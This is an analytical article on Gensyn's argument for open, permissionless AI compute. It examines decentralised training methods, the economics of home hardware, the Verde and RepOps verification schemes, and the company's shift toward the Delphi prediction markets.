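# Gensyn's Case for Open, Permissionless AI

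## The founders and their original argument, 2020–2022

Gensyn is a London company that writes software for training and running AI models on computers with many different owners. Ben Fielding and Harry Grieve founded it in 2020. The processing power that AI needs, called compute, comes mostly from specialised chips (GPUs). Fielding and Grieve argued that a few cloud providers and AI companies control most of it, and that an open worldwide market would be cheaper and fairer. They wanted that market to be permissionless, meaning that anyone who follows the published rules can buy or sell and no operator can turn them away. The company's products have changed considerably since, and by late 2026 it was working on prediction markets and on models whose training outsiders can check, but it still argues for openness. That position conflicts with a familiar idea in AI safety, that governments could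 keep dangerous AI in check by watching the small number of chips, data centres and developers it depends on.

### What training takes, and who sells it

A neural network, the kind of model behind nearly all recent AI, is a very long list of numbers (its parameters) that turn an input into an output. At first the numbers are random and the output is nonsense. Training repeats one small operation: run some examples through the network, measure how wrong the output is, work out which way to move each parameter to make the error smaller, and move it slightly. In symbols,

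θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ, D)

where θ is the full set of parameters, D the examples, L the error (usually "loss"), ∇L the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, and η the size of the step.

Training is expensive because of the number of parameters and repetitions. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters. In Gensyn's *Litepaper* (2022), the company's first public design, the founders estimated that training it required a cluster of 1,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs, or roughly 355 years on one. A thousand GPUs sharing the work perfectly would need about four months. They have to work closely together because each step starts from the parameters produced by the previous one, so nobody can send the steps to separate machines and collect the results at the end.

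In November 2022, on episode 471 of the blockchain podcast Epicenter, *Ben Fielding & Harry Grieve*, Grieve described how people get compute. Sunny published an edited transcript as *Transcribe Epicenter Interview with Gensyn Cofounders*. A student uses a laptop or rents from Amazon's cloud service, AWS. A startup uses up its free Amazon credits, then pays by the hour or books ahead at a lower price, and buys its own chips once the bills are large enough. Top universities have clusters, and Facebook had an enormous one. The founders had talked to about 150 engineers and researchers. Most struggled to get the scale they wanted, and some had filled spare bedrooms with GPUs and fans. Gensyn estimated that AWS charged about $2 an hour for a V100 that cost about $0.40 an hour to run in a data centre.

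### Fielding and Grieve

Fielding met the shortage as a doctoral student. In his field, neural architecture search, a program tries many designs for a network and keeps the best, so it trains many networks that it then discards. He began at Northumbria University in 2015 with a home-built GPU machine. Wilser recounts in *Ben Fielding* (2025), a profile for CoinDesk, that the machine was so loud it annoyed the lab and so big that Fielding had to sit with his legs to one side of it. Google was doing similar research with thousands of GPUs. "I had lots of proposals, but I couldn't run them," Fielding told Wilser.

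Wilser is not impartial, since Gensyn sponsored the season of his podcast, The People's AI, that opened with *Can AI Be Trusted?*, an interview with both founders. But Fielding's published work supports the story. Fielding and Zhang (2018) ran every experiment in *Evolving Image Classification Architectures with Enhanced Particle Swarm Optimisation* on a single consumer graphics card. To fit the search onto one card, they trained and redesigned the network at the same time, reusing parameters between designs. In 34 hours they reached an error rate of 4.78% on CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition test, which compared well with related work. The limited hardware restricted what Fielding could try, but it also pushed him towards a method that needed less computation.

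He finished the PhD in 2019 and co-founded a data-privacy startup. Grieve came from applied econometrics, the statistical side of economics. He has a postgraduate degree from Brown University and led the data research team at Cytora, a machine-learning startup, according to Entrepreneur First, the London accelerator where the two met. People join the accelerator alone, before they have a company or even an idea, to find a co-founder. According to *Meet Gensyn* (2023), a profile by Protocol Labs, one of the company's investors, they met in early 2020 and started Gensyn that summer.

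Fielding and Grieve first worked with banks on federated learning, which trains copies of a model on each data owner's machines and then merges the copies, so that the data never have to move. They came to think that the banks' bigger difficulty was getting processors to train on at all, so they set aside the question of whose data go into a model and turned to whose chips train it.

### Why a blockchain

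Neither founder was enthusiastic about blockchains at first. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, under rules for agreeing on each new entry, so that no single computer controls it. Fielding told Epicenter that he had assumed, like most engineers, that an ordinary database would do, but two problems changed his mind.

One was enrolment. If a company has to approve every supplier of compute, the network can grow only as fast as the company's paperwork, and the founders wanted no such limit. The other was cheating. A stranger who takes money to train a model may return junk, and every scheme the founders found for checking the work ended with some trusted third party who ruled on disputes. Simply redoing the job at least doubles the cost, and then somebody has to vouch for whoever redid it. With a blockchain, the network as a whole could act as the judge. Gensyn accordingly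 described a system that would assign tasks and make payments by program, with no overseer and no recourse to law. (The company has since replaced much of that design.)

Grieve's own example of large-scale computing fits this argument a bit awkwardly. By his account, Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to protein research, had more compute than Fugaku, then one of the fastest supercomputers in the world. It did this with a central organiser and no blockchain. The founders answer in the litepaper that volunteers have no motive to cheat, but that some suppliers will cheat once they earn money. That seems right, but it means Gensyn uses a blockchain because it pays strangers, and size alone would not require one. A buyer who rents from ten large data centres under ordinary contracts doesn't need a blockchain, because they can go to court.

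The founders also had a political motive. They had bonded over free speech, censorship and Edward Snowden's disclosures of mass surveillance before they looked at blockchains. Grieve told Epicenter that Gensyn should give everyone the scale that owners of large clusters enjoy, in a form that no central body could control or switch off. a16z crypto's *Building Gensyn*, a talk hosted by the venture firm that led the company's $43 million funding round in 2023, also covers permissionless training and resistance to censorship. To avoid central control, the founders gave up methods that had made checking easier for other networks. Grieve ruled out both shipping Gensyn's own hardware and relying on Intel's secure chips, because the maker of the required chip would become a choke point.

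Fielding compared the plan to HTTP, the protocol (a shared set of rules for communication between computers) that carries web pages. If the plan succeeded, people would use apps built on services built on Gensyn, and most would never hear its name.

### The argument in five steps

The five steps here are a reconstruction of the founders' theory of change, or how they expected their work to achieve its aim. Neither founder set it out as a sequence. The reconstruction draws on the litepaper, the Epicenter interview and what they told the press when they raised $6.5 million in March 2022.

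1. Compute is the bottleneck. More people have ideas for models than have the chips to train them.
2. A few firms hold it. Grieve told BusinessCloud that the dominance of providers like AWS and Microsoft's Azure made compute dearer and put "control of who-gets-what in the hands of centralised entities".
3. An open market that verifies the work can pool enough other hardware, at lower cost. In UKTN's *Gensyn funding* (2022) the company estimated that more than half of the world's potential computing power sat idle, and it projected prices 80% below Amazon's.
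4. Outsiders then train models of their own, and own them.
5. Control of AI spreads, and research speeds up. The litepaper looks forward to all of humanity exploring AI "as equal pioneers".

The founders' own experience supports the first step of the argument, but the claim is still too strong. Gensyn listed three obstacles to applied machine learning: compute, data, and knowledge (correct labels for the data). Its network would address compute, while for the other two the litepaper proposes funding, research and collaboration with other projects. The litepaper's leading example of exclusion, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, also fits poorly. Outsiders could not use the model because OpenAI chose not to publish it, and cheap compute would help them only if they could build an equivalent from scratch with their own data and know-how.

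The last step concerns the position of smaller developers relative to the biggest companies. If the market works, a university lab might train a model ten times larger than before. But if the biggest companies have also grown tenfold, research will have sped up without any shift in control. The technology doesn't favour the founders' argument here either. Computers got smaller and spread out in the 1970s, but *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026) points out that AI improves through ever more compute, data and power, which favours ever larger data centres. Steps 2 and 3 concern price and quantity, and they depend on what happened to the market after 2022.

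### Would a jointly trained model be less biased?

Fielding also argued on Epicenter that base models spread bias, a claim that does not depend on prices. Most developers start from a base model (or "foundation model") that a large organisation has trained on a huge general dataset, then adjust it with a little data of their own. Everyone who builds on the model inherits any slant from the original data, and because the organisation may keep that data secret, they have little means of finding out where the slant came from. Fielding proposed that people everywhere design and train base models together, on infrastructure that nobody owns. Developers would then start from a model "as biased as the entire global population" instead of one with the slant of a single company in California.

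The diagnosis is reasonable, but the remedy has a gap, which is visible in the training formula. The new parameters depend on the old ones, the step size, the loss and the data, but not on who owns the machine. In the 2022 design, the person who submits a task supplies the model, settings and training data, the supplier of compute runs the job as instructed, and checkers verify that the supplier did so. If ten thousand GPU owners in a hundred countries train a model on a dataset that one company in California picked, they get the same model the company would have trained itself, apart from rounding differences. The checkers should reject any result that the GPU owners' own outlook had influenced.

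Fielding did speak of designing the models collectively, so a fairer reading is that participants would also bring the data. Then somebody has to decide how much each contribution counts. Say that n communities contribute, and write L₁ to Lₙ for the loss on each one's data. Training on the pool minimises

w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

and the weights w have to come from somewhere. If they follow the amount of text, the languages with the most writing online dominate. If they follow the compute that people contribute, the model tilts towards people with spare GPUs, and Grieve mentioned that much of the early interest came from former Ethereum miners, who are not a cross-section of humanity. Equal weight per person sounds closest to what Fielding had in mind, but it would need data from billions of people who have published nothing.

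The choice of L matters as well. A model that learns only to predict text will reproduce what people commonly write, including their prejudices, and it is not obvious that anyone should want a model with the average bias of the world's population. To train it to give better answers, someone has to define "better". Gensyn planned an elected council, drawn at first largely from the company's core members and early community, to run the protocol and spend the treasury, but the litepaper has no procedure for agreeing on a dataset or an objective.

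Part of the argument still holds. The design called for training data to be stored at a publicly accessible address, so outsiders could see what had gone into a model unless the submitter had encrypted the data. Cheaper training would also mean more models to choose from, and Fielding later emphasized this second point. In The Delphi Podcast's *Ben Fielding*, recorded in March 2025, he called models "machines of bias" and said that the bias is what makes them useful. He now saw a danger in having so few models that a handful of builders export their views to everyone else. He wanted models as varied as the opinions of eight billion people, with each model shaped by the person who uses it.

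This argument is better than the one from 2022 because it no longer depends on any single model representing the whole world. But people must still be able to switch to a model that is really different. A personal model usually starts from somebody's base model, so it inherits the slant that Fielding had complained about on Epicenter. He also granted in the Delphi interview that for training a base model, with an internet's worth of data already in one place, a centralised cluster will always be the most efficient. Unless outsiders can afford to train base models anyway, the eight billion personal models would be variations on a few base models from the companies that own the clusters.

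## The economic case against concentrated compute, 2023–2024, and how it has held up

Gensyn's *GPT@home*, which Jeff Amico wrote for the company's blog in the summer of 2024, is about whether outsiders can afford to train base models. OpenAI had reportedly spent more than $3 billion on training that year. Anthropic, another frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable models of its time), expected single training runs to cost $10 billion from 2025 and $100 billion not long after. Amico argued that if only a handful of companies can pay such sums, one or two of them may end up controlling all the leading AI systems, and research will slow down because people with good ideas can't test them at scale.

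Some researchers shared his second worry. Joe Spisak of Meta and Max Ryabinin of the AI company Together had said that academics could no longer afford the experiments that matter. François Chollet, then at Google, thought that progress towards general AI had stalled and that the next breakthrough would probably come from an outsider while the big labs were busy training bigger models. His prediction has held up poorly, since language models have improved enormously, mostly at the big labs. The concern about academics doesn't depend on that prediction, and the labs' success has, if anything, made the concern more pressing.

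Amico did not expect cheaper chips to solve the problem. He thought new hardware would cut the price of a calculation by 80–90% by 2030, but that the labs' demand for computation would grow just as fast. A university with a fixed budget could buy five to ten times as much computation in 2030 as in 2024 and still fall further behind the labs. If the trend of the past decade continued, a frontier training run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ operations (single additions or multiplications). At the 40% utilisation he gave as typical, that would occupy about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia data-centre GPU of the time, or the equivalent in newer chips, for about ten months. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the world's whole stock of AI chips at only 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

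His remedy was to use hardware that people already own. During the pandemic, volunteers lent Folding@home about 2 million devices, which together reached 2.4 exaFLOPS, or 2.4 billion billion operations a second. But several labs were planning clusters of 100,000 H100s, and each cluster would reach 99 exaFLOPS. The comparison is rough because the H100 figure is for half-precision arithmetic, which is fast and good enough for training, while Folding@home's simulations used more precise numbers. Amico, who gave both figures, thought that relying on donations had limited Folding@home, and that a network that paid people in its own tokens, as Bitcoin does, could grow far larger. Fielding made a similar pitch that August at a roundtable on decentralised AI, where, according to MIT Media Lab (2024), he described how distributed devices could power AI training around the world.

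### Why ordinary training needs a data centre

Folding@home could send each volunteer a separate piece of work and wait for the answer, but machines that train one model together have to stay synchronized. In the simplest arrangement, each machine holds a full copy of the model, computes the gradient (∇L in the training formula) on its own share of the examples, and sends it to the others so that they all apply the same averaged update.

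Amico's example is a model with 1 billion parameters at 2 bytes each. Every machine has to send 2 gigabytes at every step, which takes 16 seconds at 1 gigabit per second, and the GPU may sit idle the whole time. Epoch AI puts typical home upload speeds at only about 60 megabits per second, so the same transfer would take nearly four and a half minutes. It calculated that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) this way over such connections would take 5,000 years.

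Big models don't fit on home machines either. GPT-4 took more than 10 terabytes of memory to train, while one H100 has 80 gigabytes. Labs therefore split a model across many GPUs, which must constantly exchange intermediate results.

Training runs also break down. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 H100s, it had more than 400 unexpected interruptions, or about eight a day. One failed GPU can halt all the others until the run restarts from its last saved copy. Meta was using identical machines in a purpose-built facility, whereas home PCs differ in speed and their owners switch them off.

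### Exchanging less often

Amico thought that newer methods were overcoming these problems, and the best known of them came from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each worker, which can be one machine or a small cluster, train alone for many steps before it talks to the others. All K workers start from the same parameters θ. Each takes, say, 500 ordinary steps on its own data and arrives at its own version, θₖ. The workers then share only the total change, and the common model moves by the average:

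θ_new = θ − α · (1/K) · Σ (θ − θₖ)

Here α sets the size of the joint step. With α = 1 the formula averages the K models, though DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous step. On a standard collection of web text, DiLoCo with eight workers did as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

For Amico's example the saving is dramatic, and it shrinks as the model grows or the connection slows:

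| Model (2 bytes per parameter) | Connection | One exchange | Cost per step, exchanging every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 1 gigabit/s | 16 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 1 billion parameters | 60 megabits/s | 4.4 minutes | 0.5 seconds |
| 100 billion parameters | 1 gigabit/s | 27 minutes | 3.2 seconds |
| 100 billion parameters | 60 megabits/s | 7.4 hours | 53 seconds |

These figures count a single transfer in one direction. Common averaging schemes move about twice as much data, and compression can greatly reduce the total. How much the transfer time matters depends on how long a training step takes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter run with steps of about 40 seconds. At that length, an extra 3.2 seconds per step would add only about 8% to the training time, while 53 seconds would more than double it.

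DiLoCo does not solve the memory problem, because every worker must still hold the whole model. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes, and training adds working data that is often several times larger. In practice, a worker has to be a server full of data-centre GPUs.

Later tests of the method also gave slightly worse results than the first. Epoch AI reports that going from one worker to eight reduces quality about as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 workers would need about six times as much computation as a data centre to get the same result (1.5 raised to the power log₈(10,000)). This extrapolation is crude because nobody has trained a model with anything like 10,000 workers, but a network of home PCs would need at least that many to matter.

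### What people have trained this way

When Amico wrote, decentralised training, in which machines in many places with different owners train one model over the ordinary internet, had mostly reached no more than 1–2 billion parameters. He bet correctly that it would go further. In the table, a token is a fragment of a word. The operation counts for INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B are totals that others have published. The rest are calculated using a rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

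| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Who supplied the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved contributors, at most 112 H100s |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | Open to outsiders, up to 20 contributing per round |
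| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | About 60 outside machines at a time, plus Pluralis's own |

Covenant-72B is the most impressive of these as a model. The participants trained separately for 20 minutes at a time, compressed their updates more than 146-fold, and spent about 70 seconds exchanging them, so their GPUs were working 94.5% of the time. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. Consilience scored 24.2%, roughly what guessing would get. On some other tests, Covenant-72B scored a few points lower than LLaMA-2. LLaMA-2 also came out in 2023, so Covenant-72B had roughly matched a model almost three years old.

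Lidin and colleagues also had to guard against cheating by strangers. A validator tests a participant's update on a little data to see whether it reduces the model's error. It also checks that the update helps more on the data the participant was supposed to use than on other data, which catches people who copy someone else's work. This takes less computation than the kind of check Gensyn's founders had in mind in 2022, because it tests whether an update is useful and doesn't establish that the participant ran the assigned computation.

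None of this used idle home computers. Covenant AI expected each participant to bring at least eight B200s, Nvidia's successor to the H100, and on average about 17 participants contributed to each round, so the network consisted of small data centres. It still lets more people take part in training a large model.

A closer test of *GPT@home* came in May and June 2026, when Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B mostly on consumer graphics cards (*Agora*, 2026). They split the model into seven consecutive stages, so that each machine had to hold only one, and compressed the results passing between stages about a hundredfold. Over 40 days, 330 outside machines took part, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times without stopping the run. When a large group left at once, the error rose but recovered within a few thousand steps. This is strong evidence for Amico's claim that new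 methods could cope with unreliable machines.

It is weaker evidence for using idle PCs. A participant needed a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of system memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of system memory, many times what a gaming PC has. So although most of the cards were consumer models, many were probably in rented or professional servers.

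The run also depended on an operator, Pluralis. It ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines, which supplied 30% of the processing power, and kept four more machines in each of the five middle stages. A central program called the Authorizer decided who could join, checked that participants were running unmodified software, and could shut a machine out by declining to renew its credentials. The run was therefore not permissionless in Gensyn's sense, which requires that no operator can turn people away, although Avraham and colleagues call it permissionless and anyone could apply. Of 612 internet addresses that asked to join, 208 got in at least once. Nearly all the others were refused because the run was full, which suggests that it did not lack willing suppliers. A run can't simply add every machine on offer, because extra copies of a stage can drift apart and slow the learning.

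Decentralised training runs remain far smaller than those at the frontier. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest had used about 1,000 times less computation than models such as xAI's Grok 4. Decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, against fivefold at the frontier, and at those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI considered decentralised runs of frontier size technically feasible but doubted that the networks could gather enough chips this decade. The 2026 runs support that doubt. Neither Covenant-72B nor Pluralis-8B exceeded the range of 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ operations that Epoch AI had estimated for the largest earlier runs, whereas twentyfold annual growth would require roughly 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2026.

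### Does renting out an idle PC pay?

Amico said that consumer hardware often beats data-centre cards on performance per dollar. That is plausible for the purchase price, which hardly matters if the owner bought the card for games anyway. Electricity, wear and the efficiency lost to the network still matter.

Pluralis-8B gives a figure for the last of these. Per unit of rated processing power, it processed 63% as much text as a comparable run on an H100 cluster. Home compute therefore has to be more than 37% cheaper than data-centre compute for a buyer to save money. If Gensyn's 2022 projection of prices 80% below Amazon's had been right, the buyer would still have saved about 68% after accounting for this loss, so inefficiency alone doesn't defeat the economic case.

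Electricity is a bigger problem. An RTX 4090, a top gaming card from 2022, has about a sixth of an H100's rated half-precision speed and draws up to 450 watts, against 700 for the H100. At 63% efficiency, it takes nine or ten of them to replace one H100, and together they draw about 4.3 kilowatts. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 86 cents an hour. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and the home owners charge the same for the equivalent cards together, they keep about 12 cents per card per hour, before the network's fee and the power that the rest of the PC uses. If they charge half as much to attract buyers, they keep between one and two cents.

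These are rough estimates based on an assumed rent, and people with newer cards or cheap electricity would do better. Even so, the estimates are awkward for Amico, who expected new chips to cut the price of computation by 80–90% by 2030. An 80% cut would lower the rent for an H100's worth of work from $2 to 40 cents. That is less than half the cost of the electricity the gaming cards would use, so old hardware can be idle because it is no longer worth running.

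His answer was Bitcoin, whose miners use roughly 150 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, about a hundred times what a cluster of 100,000 H100s would use. Tokens can therefore attract machines on a huge scale. But Bitcoin miners mostly run purpose-built chips that can't train a neural network, many of them in industrial facilities, so the example shows that people will invest in new equipment for a reward and has little to do with spare capacity at home. The network also looks smaller when measured in money, since Epoch AI valued its equipment at about $30 billion. That would pay for roughly one gigawatt-scale AI site, which would have been enough for a frontier training run in 2025. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4.

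### Would an open market spread ownership?

Even if the market works and the price is right, it matters who is selling. Epoch AI's count of the world's AI chips includes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which the two companies mostly keep in their own data centres to use or rent out. The largest site held less than 2% of the total, but one company can own many sites. A permissionless market can't exclude these companies. If they have the newest chips and the cheapest electricity, they could undercut small suppliers and make most of the sales.

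The market is equally open to all buyers, so a frontier lab that is short of chips can bid for the same hours as a university, and it has more money. The market would help customers whom the big providers had refused to serve and small suppliers who couldn't find customers, which answers Grieve's complaint about who decides "who-gets-what". But it wouldn't change who owns the chips, so something more would be needed for control of AI to spread as the founders expected.

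Pluralis has proposed splitting a model into stages and having each participant hold only one, which would not redistribute the chips. Nobody could then take the whole model, and the contributors could share the revenue from it. In its own run, however, Pluralis had machines in every stage and regularly saved copies, so it could have assembled the complete model at any time. Covenant-72B also depended on a large company, since its participants exchanged their updates through storage run by the internet company Cloudflare.

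Marin, an open research project, has also widened access without a market, by publishing its code, experiments and training logs as it goes. Its latest model has 535 billion parameters, with 23 billion active for each token, and the plan was to train it on 18 trillion tokens by 1 December 2026, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). That training would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B took. A project like this does more than cheaper GPUs would to address Fielding's old complaint that outsiders can't trace the source of a base model's bias.

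Marin does have an operator, and it relied on compute donated by the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori. Gensyn's founders, wary of depending on any one chipmaker, could fairly object that Marin's next run may need another gift. A permissionless network would remove that dependence if it could gather as much compute, but neither the Covenant-72B run nor the Pluralis-8B run came close.

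## From compute market to prediction markets and auditable models, 2025–2026

Covenant AI checked whether strangers' updates improved its model, and Pluralis controlled the software that participants ran. Gensyn wanted a stricter proof that a supplier had run exactly the computation the buyer ordered, and wanted it to work for any job.

In the 2022 design, a "solver" trained the model and saved copies of its state at intervals, called checkpoints. A "verifier" reran parts of the job and measured how far its results were from the solver's. A "whistleblower" checked the verifier and could earn a reward by proving it wrong. The design drew on proof-of-learning, a technique that tolerates small differences between the original run and the rerun.

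Gensyn's researchers later moved away from this. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), which Fielding co-wrote, concluded that such techniques lack rigorous guarantees and pointed to practical attacks on them. A cryptographic proof that a machine ran a program correctly is much stronger, but producing one takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. Proving a single training step takes about 15 minutes even for a network of 125 million parameters.

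### Finding the first wrong operation

With Verde, the buyer gives the same job to two or more suppliers. If their results match, the buyer accepts them. If not, a referee with very little computing power works out who is wrong. The referee can be the buyer or a program on a blockchain. This works because two runs that start the same and end differently must diverge at some operation.

Take a job of 80,000 training steps and two suppliers who disagree:

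1. Each supplier sends the referee a hash of its checkpoint after every 4,000 steps, 20 in all. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if even one digit changes.
2. The referee finds the first interval in which the hashes differ. The suppliers rerun only that interval and send hashes every 200 steps, then every 10, then every step, until the referee has the first training step on which they disagree.
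3. One step contains many operations, such as matrix multiplications. The suppliers send hashes covering the inputs and outputs of each one, and the referee finds the first operation where the inputs match and the outputs don't.
4. The referee reruns that one operation and rejects any supplier whose output was wrong.

With N checkpoints at each level, the suppliers repeat 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1) of the job, or about 5% for N = 20. Using 100 checkpoints cuts that to about 1%, but storage for a model with 8 billion parameters rises from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

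The buyer gets the right result if at least one supplier is honest, which is a better guarantee than a majority vote offers. If all of them cheat, the buyer gets a wrong result, and if they agree on it, the referee has no dispute to settle. This is a worry in a permissionless network, where one person can enrol under many names. If a cheat controls a fifth of the suppliers and the network picks two at random, both will be his 4% of the time. If the buyer pays for a third run, all three will be his 0.8% of the time. Making cheats forfeit a deposit doesn't fully solve this, because he can behave honestly whenever any of the chosen suppliers isn't his.

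### Making different chips agree

Verde also requires honest suppliers to produce identical digits, which they don't do by default. Computers round after nearly every operation, so the order of a sum affects the answer. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Real chips keep more digits but still round, and a GPU splits a long sum into parallel pieces and combines them in an order that depends on its design. Two Nvidia GPUs, the A100 and the H100, can therefore give different results for the same job, and a single different digit changes the hash.

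Gensyn's answer is RepOps, a library of operations that adds numbers in the same fixed order on every chip. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe several other reasons chips produce different results. Some hardware rounds once when it multiplies and then adds, and some rounds twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero. Random-number generators also differ. RepOps imposes one convention for each, so different hardware produces exactly the same digits, a property called bitwise reproducibility.

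This slows the work down. Arun and colleagues measured an overhead of about 60% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on an A100. Since Verde needs at least two suppliers, a verified job would cost about 3.2 times as much as an unverified one. At Gensyn's projected price of 80% below Amazon's, the buyer would still save 36%. But Donaghy and colleagues later found that training with RepOps on 48 H100s was 5.2 times slower than with a well-tuned version of PyTorch, the standard software. With two suppliers at that speed, the buyer would pay about twice Amazon's price. The tests used different chips and baselines, so the results don't contradict each other, but the second is closer to the slowdown a customer with modern hardware would see.

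RepOps is also proprietary. *Welcome*, the front page of Gensyn's developer documentation, sets licence terms for parts of the company's Reproducible Execution Environment (REE), which uses RepOps to run finished models. Each run produces a receipt that others can check by repeating the run, but some receipts from earlier versions no longer verify on the current one. This puts Gensyn in much the same position as the secure-chip makers on whom Fielding and Grieve had refused to depend. Software is easier to replace than a chip, though someone else would have to write a library that rounds in exactly the same way.

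### What two million models amounted to

In early 2025 Gensyn released RL Swarm, its first widely used training software. RL Swarm uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Fielding told CoinDesk (2025) that a reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 learns to critique its own thinking, and that RL Swarm extends this by having models on different machines critique one another. Gensyn published the code under an open-source licence so anyone with consumer or data-centre hardware could run it. A few weeks later it connected RL Swarm to a blockchain test network.

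Participants trained their own copies of a model, so the machines didn't have to keep one shared set of parameters synchronized. This avoided most of the communication problem, but it also meant that the swarm wasn't building one large model out of many people's chips. Gensyn supplied an unmodified 1.54-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family for participants to adjust locally, according to *Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct* (2025), a page from the model-hosting service Featherless. One participant's model, listed in Featherless' *Qwen3 0.6B Gensyn Swarm voracious pesty penguin* (2025), was even smaller.

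When its token sale opened on 15 December 2025, Gensyn reported that the test network had trained more than 2 million models, with over 165,000 users and 90 million transactions. That is about 12 models per user. If most of the models resembled these examples, they were lightly adjusted copies of small models that a large company had already trained. The counts are decent evidence that strangers will install training software and join a network without approval, which was one of the founders' two reasons for using a blockchain. But they don't measure the quality of the models, and because the network used test tokens, they don't show that anyone would pay for the work. Some users may also have been the same person, since anyone hoping for a future reward had a motive to open several accounts.

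Gensyn's token sale raised $11.7 million after refunds, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026). Gensyn had raised another $16.7 million in October 2025, in a round led by a16z crypto that valued the network at $1 billion, counting every planned token. Total funding since 2020 was more than $78 million. Gensyn intended the token for payments, deposits and governance. Binance's *Gensyn's Vision* puts the initial circulation, on 29 April 2026, at 13.08% of a fixed supply of 10 billion tokens. If voting power is proportional to token holdings, control of the network will depend heavily on who receives the rest.

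### Delphi

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if some event happens. If a share pays $1, a price of 60 cents suggests that traders put the chance at about 60%. Gensyn opened a prediction market called Delphi on the test network in December 2025. At first, users could bet on which open AI model would score best on a set of tests. In Gensyn's *Introducing Delphi*, Fielding presented it as a way to back open-source models directly instead of investing in private companies such as OpenAI.

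That version set prices with a form of the logarithmic market scoring rule. In the standard rule, the price of outcome i is

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / Σ e^(qⱼ/b)

where qᵢ is the number of shares sold on that outcome, the sum runs over all outcomes, and b controls how much money it takes to move the price. With b = 100, a yes-or-no market opens at 50 cents. Buying 50 "yes" shares costs about $28 and moves the price to 62 cents. The formula always quotes a price, so traders needn't wait for someone to take the other side, which suits obscure questions with few traders. Somebody has to cover its losses, though, which can reach b times the logarithm of the number of outcomes, or $69 in this example.

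Gensyn launched Delphi, which it calls an information market, on 22 April 2026. Binance describes this as a launch on the main network, where trades involve real money, but Fielding told The Block that day that he expected the main network in the coming weeks. Users create markets on any topic, and a creator earns 1.5% of the trading volume if the market settles successfully. The protocol takes another 0.5%, which Gensyn said it would use to buy its token and destroy part of what it bought, although its press release promised creators a market "without platform gatekeepers taking a cut" (Gensyn, 2026). At launch, anyone could trade, but creators needed an invitation, so Delphi wasn't yet permissionless for them. Fielding said the list of invited creators would grow until the platform was fully open.

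The market's creator chooses an AI model in advance to decide the outcome. The model's parameters stay fixed, and anyone can use REE to rerun its reasoning and confirm that it gave the stated answer. This prevents an operator from quietly changing the result, but the answer can still be wrong, because a model can misread a news report and whoever chooses the evidence can influence the verdict. Gensyn warns in its documentation that results from outside tools, which would include a web search, are reproducible only if the application records them and replays them exactly. The company has also studied how to combine an AI's ruling with a vote in disputed cases, which suggests that it doesn't expect rerunning the model to settle every case.

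### Why a prediction market would keep AI open

Gensyn argued in its launch post that AI can benefit people only if its infrastructure is open. Trades on an information market are public, so any model can learn from the prices. The company compared this to the internet's effect on publishing. Models would buy information from people, people would get better forecasts from the models' trading, and no private platform would own what they learned.

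Prediction markets address the shortage of data and labels, which the 2022 plan left to others, because each settled market produces a question, a history of probabilities and an outcome. But Gensyn acknowledged that these markets can price only a narrow set of questions with clear outcomes, so they can't replace the huge general datasets used to train base models. Delphi's much larger rivals, Polymarket and Kalshi, also make their prices public.

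The bigger difficulty, as with an open compute market, is that frontier labs can use the market too, and they have the most compute to learn from its prices.

### The change of direction

By August 2026 Gensyn listed RL Swarm as a legacy product in its documentation, with the note "No official swarms are running at this time." The other legacy products included CodeAssist, a coding assistant, and BlockAssist, in which AI agents learned from people playing Minecraft. In September Gensyn hired two specialists in prediction markets, Rafael Frongillo as head of research and Bo Waggoner as a researcher. By November Gensyn described itself on its homepage as a research and production lab with a mission to build "machines that predict the future". Its *Research* page lists prediction markets and forecasting first, though it still includes verification and training across many machines.

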